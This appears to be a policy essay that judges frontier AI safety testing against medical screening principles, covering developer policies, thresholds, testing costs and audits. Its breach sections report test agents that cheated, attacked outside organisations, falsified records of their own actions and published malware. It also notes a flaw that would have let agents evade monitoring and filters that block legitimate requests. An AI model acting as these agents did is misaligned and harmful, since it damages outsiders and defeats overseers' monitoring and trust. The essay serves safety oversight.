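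The companies also revise these lines while using them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists five changes, two of which reword thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too, though the 2025 version was still in use when the company released GPT-6.1 Terra in October. Revision is reasonable when knowledge is growing, but a company that can move the line during testing could also move it to suit a model it wants to sell. Anthropic at least publishes a log of its changes, so outsiders can check for this.

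### Anthropic's dropped commitment

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

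Anthropic's main reason was that the overall danger depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The company wrote that this situation had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It had also found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid and now prefers to require a strong argument for safety.

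Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research. It will delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that all those at this level have contained the risk. If several companies are close together and some are careless, which is more likely than either situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

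Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included this change in a list of complaints about the company. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the list with costly steps the company had taken, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological requests very aggressively. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November Anthropic also postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its security and safeguards, though no incident had forced it to.

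These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give something up for safety, but they don't replace the commitment. A policy on whom to treat is meant to let people know in advance what a result will lead to. Under the present policy, whether a finding stops a model could depend on what Anthropic believes about its rivals. That may be the best choice open to a single company, and if so, it is a reason for a line that binds all companies.

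OpenAI's framework has a related gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, argued that the framework was not much of a commitment because it mostly left out how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. At the Critical level, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development only until it has specified adequate safeguards, which is less than showing that they work.

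### Decisions made in doubt

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as High for biology and chemistry, although it had no definite evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It took the same precaution in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking.

Astra went through the borderline stage in under four weeks. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. On 18 August it wrote of "preliminary evidence". In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it said that after further tests it believed the model met the threshold. OpenAI had tightened its controls on Astra in the meantime, without waiting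 for certainty.

Anthropic has judged that its models have reached the first of its chemical and biological thresholds but not the second. It began applying the stricter protections as a precaution in 2025, with Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's hardest decision was whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for automated research. In February 2026 it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore wrote the kind of risk report that a crossing would have required. This was a sensible way to handle a borderline case, because the report was useful whether or not the model had crossed.

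Anthropic's current threshold is met if AI could replace all of the company's research staff at competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Whether the pace has doubled depends heavily on the measure used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than a doubling. METR used a measure closer to what the policy requires and estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which puts the company almost exactly at the threshold.

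METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the company as basing this on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, dated a day before the declaration, Anthropic said that this model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns the company's overall progress and the other a single model, so whether the threshold is met can depend on which of these the policy assesses.

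### Is it right to act on doubt?

Wilson and Jungner would have left most borderline patients alone. Treatment was often unpleasant, could last for life, and had not been shown to help them. The case for leaving a borderline AI model alone is weaker, because a missed danger could harm the public and a developer can lift a restriction later. The next model may well need the same safeguards, so the developer is often just installing them early.

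The record on hacking supports acting early, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months after the company's precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex. The 2025 precautions in biology look more like treating borderline diabetes. More than a year later, nobody has established whether they were necessary, because the trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to settle the question.

Wilson and Jungner warned about treatments that become routine before anyone has tested them. A developer that classifies a model as dangerous as a precaution should therefore say what evidence would reverse the decision, and pay someone to collect it. Anthropic relaxed one of its thresholds in 2024, when it decided that early signs of a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own did not justify stricter safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing. Wilson and Jungner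 similarly wanted borderline patients to receive follow-up without treatment.

A threshold also stops being useful when every model falls on the same side of it. OpenAI now gives its Critical rating to a model that it sells for $1 per million input tokens and recommends for processing invoices. The rating may be correct, but Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so nobody can use the rating to identify which of its newer models needs the most caution.

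### Verdict on principle 8

**Frontier AI testing fails Principle 8, an agreed policy on whom to treat.** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written policy, and OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that a policy can lead to action before the evidence is complete. But the companies have not agreed on where to draw the line. They define the dangers differently, decide for themselves whether a model has crossed the line, and can change their definitions. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and OpenAI's proposal for common thresholds in November suggests that the industry did not already have them.

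Better tests alone would not change this verdict, because where to draw the line is partly a choice about how much risk the public should bear. Developers or a regulator would need to settle the definitions before testing a model and apply any changes only to later models. They would also need a category for uncertain results, with fixed precautions and a review date. Someone outside the company would need to confirm each model's category.

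## Harm, consent and cost of the testing itself

Even a developer with a sound policy on test results has to justify running the tests. Wilson and Jungner's sixth principle is that the test should be acceptable to the population, and their ninth is that the cost should be in balance with other medical spending. The 2008 list adds that the overall benefits of screening should outweigh the harm. These demands can be hard to meet when testing AI models too. In 2026, several tests harmed organisations that had nothing to do with the testing.

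### Who has to accept the test

Wilson and Jungner thought a test's acceptability depended on the risk people faced, how well health education had prepared them, and how unpleasant the test was. In one Maryland county, nearly 80% of women accepted a cervical test that used a sample they collected themselves, a higher rate than for the usual smear. An internal examination of the lower bowel was good at finding precancerous changes, but so unpleasant that Wilson and Jungner thought it suitable only for selected groups. In both cases, the people who would undergo the test could refuse it.

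An AI developer can refuse testing but bears only part of the risk. Users may have to wait longer for a model or find that it refuses more requests, though they also gain protection. Outsiders whose computers a model might attack during a test are in the worst position, because they don't know about the test. Andermann and colleagues included informed choice and respect for autonomy among the newer criteria, but testers couldn't ask every organisation on the internet for permission before a hacking test. As a reasonable substitute, they could keep their tests away from outsiders, tell them quickly if that fails, and pay for any damage.

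### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, on several models without their usual safeguards. Each agent (a copy of a model working on a task with tools) was supposed to work alone and without internet access. The set included 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how OpenAI's scoring program worked. The agents had already worked out correct answers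 by cheating, but they believed the program would also check how they had obtained them. It made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

OpenAI's technical report says that agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained some internal data. The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used an account at another organisation to store material.

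Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a round-the-clock response in which staff rebuilt compromised machines and replaced credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. It reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew that a test was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

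OpenAI had several chances to prevent the breach:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a service that they shared. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

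Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

Early accounts made the agents sound fairly innocent. Fortune (2026) suggested that they might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Transcripts OpenAI published a month later are less reassuring. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning but argued that the goal was still to find a solution, while other agents refused to take part.

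The outside investigation also had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified a small part of the record of its own actions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, but they said the report noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admitted that some of their editing was influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the warnings, so the public record of those mistakes comes mostly from OpenAI.

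METR has since called for independent investigations to trace such behaviour to the training that caused it. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### Breaches that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of these runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

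The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that supplied the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the access was open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to break out of its environment.

| Model | What it did | When there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, took credentials from one company and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised this and continued |
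| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, one of them at a security company whose credentials it then used | Suspected this, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

The newest of the three models behaved best. Anthropic was cautious about this result because three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison, and even the newest model went further than the company wanted before it stopped.

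In another case, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet during its own evaluation, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). This rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's much lower 6 in 141,006, because Anthropic counted successful break-ins across many kinds of hacking test, while the institute counted all unsanctioned actions in a single evaluation. Meta and Google have disclosed similar cases.

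### Did the testers break the rule of first doing no harm?

Wilson and Jungner warned investigators not to neglect the rule of first doing no harm in their enthusiasm for attacking disease early. They worried about patients receiving unpleasant treatment they did not need. Hugging Face has a stronger complaint than those patients because it never agreed to take part.

The harm also seems to have been avoidable. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and supporting software from the public ChatGPT.

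The argument for the tests is that they exposed a serious danger and did limited harm. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and expects many other companies' models to have similar abilities soon. On this view, it was better to learn what such agents can do from a breach that one company contained within days than from an attack by criminals or a model that millions of people were already using.

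Two facts weaken the comparison with release. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the breach, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. A better comparison is with what would have happened inside OpenAI if it had run no hacking tests. Agents had already set up a message board and reached the internet during ordinary training in May, so cancelling the tests would have left the underlying problem in place.

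The tests produced valuable information, but OpenAI could have learned most of it without harming anyone. Testers have good reason to remove safeguards that stop a model from trying to hack, because they want to know whether it can. They have much less reason to go without monitoring, which doesn't prevent the model from showing its abilities. If OpenAI had caught its agents a day before the breach, it would have learned nearly as much about what they would do.

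Luck also helped limit the damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about a test, not trying to destroy anything. The malicious software that Mythos 5 published to a public registry was available for only about an hour before the registry automatically removed it.

### What changed in test containment

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely and shut down the research model. It now requires high-risk model-written code to run on isolated virtual machines with two separate layers of network control, so that a single failure should not give the code internet access. It is also building tools that let staff quickly stop a whole class of tests. In training, it has begun to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely, which addresses one of the causes of the breach. Of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198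 that no model had solved.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised to monitor transcripts continuously and to check its suppliers more rigorously. It thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if its instructions had clearly listed the systems it was allowed to attack.

These changes are sensible, but little evidence yet shows that they are enough. OpenAI's September breach happened after the company had begun tightening its controls, and training pauses at both companies could only provide temporary protection.

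Better containment can also make a test less informative, because a model may more easily recognise a sealed environment as artificial. Anthropic wants a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. Clearer instructions also protect outsiders, but they don't show what a model does when its instructions are vague. One way around this is to simulate the outsiders. The AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra imitation targets in simulated supply-chain attacks, so it could observe the model's behaviour without putting real outsiders at risk.

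### What the testing costs

Wilson and Jungner expected screening to raise the total cost of medical care, because it finds more people who need attention. In a screening survey in Baltimore, 32% of those tested had at least one major abnormality, and diagnosing and treating such people costs far more than screening them.

Running a test can also be the cheapest part of testing an AI model. A run on the Zero Energy cyber range costs $50, for example, but the range took months of work to build. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in free API credits, which pay for the use of a company's models, to investigate a single incident. OpenAI has given a figure for the computing cost of its new monitoring, but not for the cost of the rest of its response to the breach.

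Gundlach and colleagues found in November 2025 that the cost of running frontier benchmarks had risen by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. At those rates, a benchmark that costs $10,000 to run today would cost between $90,000 and $3.2 million in two years.

Whether developers can afford this depends on how fast their other spending grows. If a developer's total spending triples every year, testing costs that also triple take up the same share of the budget, but costs that rise 18-fold in a year take up six times the share. No developer seems to have published what it spends on testing for dangerous capabilities, so outsiders can't work out the present share.

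Rising costs are probably a bigger problem for independent testers than for developers, who earn money from the models. METR takes no payment from companies for its assessments but accepts free credits. If tests become much more expensive, outside testers will depend more on the companies they are supposed to check.

Wilson and Jungner accepted relatively uneconomic screening for conditions with serious consequences, which would cover most of the dangers that AI developers test for. But they also noted that where nearly everyone has parasitic worms, treating the whole population can be cheaper than confirming each diagnosis first.

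Hacking ability may be approaching that point. OpenAI has rated several successive models Critical, so it could assume that the next model of similar size will also be Critical and install the full safeguards from the start. It could then spend less on confirming the rating and more on checking whether the safeguards work. This would not make sense for biology, where nobody knows how much the models help.

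### The cost of false alarms

Even when a developer is right to install a safeguard, it can raise false alarms of its own by blocking harmless requests. In medical terms, this is a side effect of the treatment, and it burdens people who have done nothing wrong.

Hugging Face ran into this problem while investigating the July breach. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

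Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards, and advised other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. That is good advice for a company with the necessary hardware and expertise. A small hospital or charity would probably have neither, and may not have time during an attack to apply for approved access to a restricted model.

As with any test for something rare, even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than dangerous ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 requests in a million are malicious, and that a filter blocks 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It would block 95 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, or about 105 legitimate requests for each malicious one. It would also wrongly block security staff and biologists more often than most people, because their questions look much more like an attacker's.

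Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm the blocking prevents. Turning away 105 people is worth it to stop a serious attack, but much less so if the attacker could simply use another model. Developers could help others judge this by publishing how often their filters block requests that a human reviewer later considers legitimate.

### Verdicts on acceptability, cost and net benefit

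**Principle 6, that the test should be acceptable, is met for developers, but hacking tests do not meet it for the outsiders they put at risk.** Developers test their models willingly, and written tests put hardly anybody else at risk. Hugging Face and the organisations that Claude attacked had no say, and at least two of them did not know what had happened until Anthropic told them. Hugging Face's chief executive was forgiving afterwards, but the company had not consented. Hacking tests would meet the principle if independent reviewers checked the containment before each high-risk test, and if developers committed in advance to notifying and compensating anyone they harmed.

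**Nobody can yet assess whether testing meets principle 9, which calls for a reasonable balance of costs.** The known costs look modest for companies that train frontier models, and the possible harms are grave enough to justify some inefficiency. But before anyone could compare the costs of testing with spending on development or on other ways of reducing the same risks, developers would have to publish what they spend on testing and how long it delays their releases.

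**There is also not yet enough evidence to judge whether testing meets the 2008 criterion that benefits should outweigh harms, although well-contained tests probably do.** The known harm from testing is limited. Test results led OpenAI to restrict Astra's hacking features and to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody knows how much harm those decisions prevented. A public register of every test that affected outsiders would give a better count of the harm. To estimate the benefit, researchers would need to measure how much the safeguards added after a positive result hinder a capable attacker, and how much legitimate work they block.

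## Testing as a continuing and audited programme

A test before release describes a model at one moment. Wilson and Jungner's tenth principle is that case-finding should be a continuing process. Several of the criteria that Andermann and colleagues listed in 2008 also concern a programme that runs for years: whether it has clear objectives and a defined target population, whether anyone checks its quality, and whether it is fair and effective.

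### Why one test is not enough

In 1951 a screening programme for dockers around San Francisco Bay led to over 19% new diagnoses. Wilson and Jungner noted that a repeat ten years later still led to 14%. They also thought that a regular programme would become cheaper and more efficient with practice, which a single screening "week" cannot.

Better software can change what people can do with a model even if its weights stay the same. Project Naptime got much better results from GPT-4 Turbo this way, so a developer who had cleared that model on its first result would have been wrong.

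Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes a model's weights. A developer may use it to add a skill, or an attacker to remove refusals. Safeguards can also fail long after release, because users keep looking for new jailbreaks and can publish the ones they find.

Under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. The second rule is more useful because a model can have a successor before its first six-monthly review is due. For example, OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

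A test just before release also comes too late for anything the model does inside the company before then. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face breach, because they arose much earlier. A model with harmful aims might run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, or sabotage the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model, and testing the model alone cannot reveal that.

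Apollo has a stake in this conclusion because it was working to become an embedded evaluator (an outside tester with a place inside the company). The breach still supports the conclusion, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, so no pre-release test would have been due.

### Testing during training and after release

Developers have long planned to test more than once. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies typically plan evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. OpenAI says in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it runs evaluations throughout training and deployment and uses them to plan both.

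On 28 September 2026, after its second breach, OpenAI proposed a stricter requirement in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context of use, so an argument that holds for a model in a sealed environment gives little evidence about the same model with internet access.

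OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned. Its guidelines are more concrete. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them, developers should:

- stop rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their training tasks
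- track how often models recognise tests, and set levels at which this blocks further progress
- hide a model's reasoning from the automated graders, so that training does not teach it to disguise its thoughts
- use models from the current training run to attack the environment that contains them, after a safety analysis
- store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter
- run live monitoring with high recall (another word for sensitivity) that can pause a run automatically

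Most of these respond to a known failure. Tamper-proof records, for example, would have helped the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, in which some agents falsified parts of their records. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

By November OpenAI had extended the idea to later stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and use by the public, with a safety review between stages. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it is least sure of the model's behaviour. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once more people have access to a model, the company relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

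By its own account, OpenAI's monitoring is close to what a continuing programme should look like. The company says it monitors frontier models in "most" settings, including all internal uses with tools, so some settings are unmonitored. Its safety group "may" review the decisions, so that review does not seem to be automatic. Monitoring after release can catch people misusing a model, but finding out what the model could do with next year's software requires repeating the capability tests.

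### Which models escape testing

A screening programme has to define its target population before anyone can measure how much of it the programme reaches. Laws have begun to define that population for AI. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, while California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones.

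OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to externally deployed models that meet either definition. It covers internal models only in some cases, where there is a risk that a model could get around human oversight. Only the company's voluntary policies cover its other internal models.

Open-weight models are harder to cover. Their developers can test them before release, but an attacker would probably choose a version that somebody has since retrained, and nobody is responsible for testing all such versions.

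Developers without a safety policy are another gap. METR counted twelve published policies, which cover many of the best-known companies but not everyone who can train or modify a capable model. Compute thresholds also miss smaller models that become dangerous when given better tools.

The 2008 list includes equity, meaning that the entire target population should have access to screening. Models don't benefit from being tested, so the closest equivalent is that equally dangerous models should be tested equally well, wherever they come from. The Baltimore project suggests how this could fail, because the people who attended were less likely to need medical care than those who did not. Companies that invite outside testers are probably more careful than those that don't, so the most thorough testing may go to the models that need it least.

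### Who checks the testers

Quality assurance in screening means regularly checking whether the tests are as good as the organisers think. Song and colleagues wanted testers to secure and maintain their materials, which makes it harder for developers to game the tests. Charnock and colleagues added that outsiders can repeat a test properly only if they keep access to the same model after its developer replaces it. They also pointed out that the EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means in practice.

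Governments now have some power to check AI developers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on the most capable general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine the developer. In the United States, Illinois has an audit law, and California has a registry for auditors. It is unclear whether any of these measures had led to an outside audit of a frontier model by December 2026. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

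There was still no general federal requirement in September 2026. That month, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company wanted mandatory national safety rules based on models' capabilities and would support state laws until Congress acted.

Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its pledge risks embarrassment but faces no legal penalty.

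| Check on developers | What it provides | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Legal power to inspect, test and fine | In force since August |
| New York's RAISE Act | State law on frontier developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord | A pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators | Signed in September, voluntary |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for a METR team | Under way since October |
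| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Access for four organisations, with narrower terms | Agreements signed in November |

Anthropic's scheme is the most detailed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026, in Spanish) reports that six METR researchers received company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

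Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its own assessments. The company can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thought each redaction was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need its permission to publish. A favourable report from such an evaluator is weaker evidence for outsiders, who can't know whether the company blocked an unfavourable one.

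Anthropic compared the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The daily access is similar, but METR is there because Anthropic invited it, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, thought the assessors well chosen and the investigations valuable, but concluded that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which sets a lower standard. The agreements are only a first phase, so the access may still improve.

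Auditors with inside access can find problems that no test of a finished model would reveal. METR and Redwood Research discovered a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the specific safety claims a developer makes, and report the results publicly. For example, an evaluator could test the claim "Our monitoring covers all internal uses with tools" by looking for a use that the monitoring misses, whereas "We take safety seriously" is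 too vague to test.

### Has anyone shown that testing reduces harm?

Nobody seems to have shown that pre-deployment testing reduces the harm done by AI models. There is good evidence that tests change what companies do, as when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Showing that this prevented harm would require knowing what would have happened if the company had released the model.

American screening programmes had the same difficulty in the 1950s. They tested large numbers of people and counted the new diagnoses, but Wilson and Jungner found them hard to evaluate because the organisers generally could not follow up the people they had diagnosed, and different programmes used different methods. In Baltimore, where someone did follow up, people who attended screening were no less likely to die over the next five years than people of the same age who did not. A large number of diagnoses was therefore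 not evidence that screening lengthened lives, although the Baltimore result didn't prove that screening was useless, since the two groups may have differed in other ways.

AI developers are in a similar position. They can report how many tests they ran and safeguards they added, and their methods differ too much to compare easily.

### The closing window for trials

Wilson and Jungner warned that once a treatment is routine, a trial of it seems unethical. This had already happened with glaucoma. Treatment had become normal before anyone had developed the controlled trial, so doctors felt obliged to prescribe something whose benefit nobody had measured. Wilson and Jungner feared the same would happen next with mild high blood pressure. If drugs for it came into general use, investigators would have to rely on long-term death statistics, which are much harder to interpret.

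It is probably too late to run a trial of AI testing as a whole, in which some frontier models would be released untested. Developers have promised to test their frontier models, and few people would accept such a trial. We could never have learned much from one anyway, because only a handful of frontier models appear each year and catastrophes are so rare that the tested and untested groups might both have none for decades.

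Wilson and Jungner also described two practical problems with long screening trials. People in the comparison group ask for the tests too, and both groups lose members over time. Trials of AI testing would face similar problems, because developers would copy useful safeguards from one another, and they replace their models within months.

The parts of a testing programme can still be studied in randomised trials. Nobody yet knows how much embedded evaluators add to ordinary outside testing, or which kind of monitoring catches the most problems. A company could randomly choose which of its training runs receive an additional outside review and count the problems found in each group. It could do this now, while outside review is scarce and some runs have to go without it anyway. Once every run has a reviewer, taking one away will look reckless, and the comparison will no longer be possible.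 Anthropic and OpenAI have given outsiders different amounts of access, which allows a rough comparison in the meantime, but it would be hard to separate the effect of access from the many other differences between the two companies.

### Tracing missed cases back to the tests

Where trials are impossible, developers can at least study their failures. Breast screening programmes do this with interval cancers, which appear after a clean mammogram and before the next one is due. Radiologists re-examine the earlier image to decide whether the cancer was visible on it. If it was, whoever first read the image made a mistake; otherwise, the test could not have found the cancer or it began later.

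Auditors of AI incidents could ask the same questions, since each kind of failure needs a different remedy. The Hugging Face breach would count largely as a reading error, because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May and June. Other incidents might involve an ability that testers had failed to bring out, or a behaviour nobody had thought to test for.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a framework that OpenAI announced on 16 September for collecting cases of misaligned behaviour. Staff report cases to senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, and the company may tell the public before it has finished investigating. OpenAI also published six previously undisclosed incidents. One occurred in October 2025, about eleven months before the company disclosed it. A model could not find the information it needed, uploaded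 a file to a public hosting site and later tried to cite that file as its source.

A separate review of past activity led OpenAI to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, The Straits Times reported. Only a few organisations were named in public, so a count based on published incidents alone would have been far too low.

No developer appears to have published the second half of the audit yet, a list that matches each incident with the earlier tests of that model and explains why those tests did not prevent it. Even a complete list would include only the harm that somebody noticed. At least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing, and misuse of an open-weight model on a private computer may never be discovered.

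### Planting dangers and releasing in stages

A developer can also build a known danger into a model and see whether testers find it. A positive control does this for a single test. A programme could check the whole process, including whether staff read the results correctly and pass on a warning, by sending testers a mixture of altered and ordinary models without telling them which are which. This would also measure how often testers raise false alarms, at least for the kinds of danger built into the altered models.

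Such an exercise would not need many models to be useful. If testers found the planted danger in each of 20 altered models, they could be 95% confident of finding at least 86% of dangers of that kind. The figure would not apply to a danger that arose by itself, particularly in a model that was hiding it. But a team that missed half the planted dangers would learn something important without putting the public at risk. OpenAI's attempts to break its own containment work on the same principle, and they uncovered flaws the company had not known about.

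Staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few customers before everybody else, is the only one of these substitutes that could measure harm directly. But companies choose the first customers because they trust them, so these customers, like the volunteers in Baltimore, are the least likely to reveal a problem. Choosing some of the early customers at random, or randomly varying the safeguards they receive, would give a fairer comparison.

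Testing a safeguard through staged release takes many accounts. Suppose one account in 10,000 makes a serious attempt at misuse each month, and a new safeguard halves this rate. A developer would need about 470,000 accounts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a month. A popular chatbot has enough users for that. However, successful attacks are much rarer than attempts, and no staged release could measure the effect on catastrophes. It would also be wrong to withhold a safeguard already supported by good evidence, so a trial should compare two plausible safeguards rather than one safeguard with none. For open-weight models, staged release works only until the developer publishes the weights.

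### Verdicts on principle 10 and the 2008 criteria

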